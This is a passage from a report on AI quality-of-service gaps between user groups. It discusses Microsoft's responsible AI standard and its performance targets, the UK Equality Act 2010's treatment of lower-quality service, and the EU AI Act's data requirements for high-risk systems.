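The weakness of disclosure is that a company could measure a gap, publish it and do nothing to fix it. Raman and colleagues accept that information doesn't guarantee accountability, though they expect publicity to put pressure on companies. Asking for more than disclosure may be unrealistic for a general-purpose model whose uses are unknown. But the deployer of a shopping assistant knows what it is for, and could reasonably commit to a minimum quality of service.

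Microsoft's 2022 standard goes further here. Product teams must check whether their data includes the groups at risk and collect more where it doesn't. If the product misses its targets, they must reconsider its design, including the training data and method, to help groups below the minimum and reduce the gaps. The standard acknowledges it is "seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs" and tells teams to consult a lawyer.

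Teams set their own targets, though, so they could choose easy ones. The wording also seems to make the minimum optional, since teams must document "any" minimum they set but "the" maximum gap. In the example with four versions, a team with a maximum gap of ten points and no minimum could release either 88/80 or 70/70. Adding a 75 percent minimum would rule out 70/70.

Microsoft has since rewritten the standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the new version has separate requirements for models, platform services and applications, and for developing and deploying them, which resembles the division that Raman and colleagues propose. Some requirements always apply, and others apply only in particular situations. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* also describes work on languages that training data covers poorly, including a public ranking of speech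 recognisers in 39 African languages. The ranking puts some pressure on every company in it.

### When worse service is unlawful

In Great Britain, worse service can break the law. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits those who provide services to the public, whether paid or free, from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex or disability. Under section 31, failing to provide a service includes providing it at a lower quality than the public usually gets. The discrimination doesn't have to be deliberate. A company discriminates indirectly if a rule or practice it applies to everyone puts people of one ethnic or national origin, for example, at a particular disadvantage, and the company can't show that the rule or practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Service providers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, so a company whose only phone line is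 a voice assistant that can't understand people who stammer could be breaching this duty.

The Act doesn't cover every group in this report. It doesn't protect dialect or accent in themselves, though they often go with ethnic or national origin, and it doesn't protect a lack of schooling at all. A court's response to a statistical gap in a chatbot's answers is also harder to predict than its response to a clear refusal to serve someone.

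The European Union's AI Act has no general rule that a system must work equally well for everyone. Its strictest requirements are for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. The data for these systems must be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors. Raman and colleagues point out that an earlier draft was stricter about errors, and that the criteria for high risk emphasise health and safety more than bias. The instructions for a high-risk system must also describe, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A shopping assistant would normally fall outside these requirements, even if it failed on most questions in one dialect.
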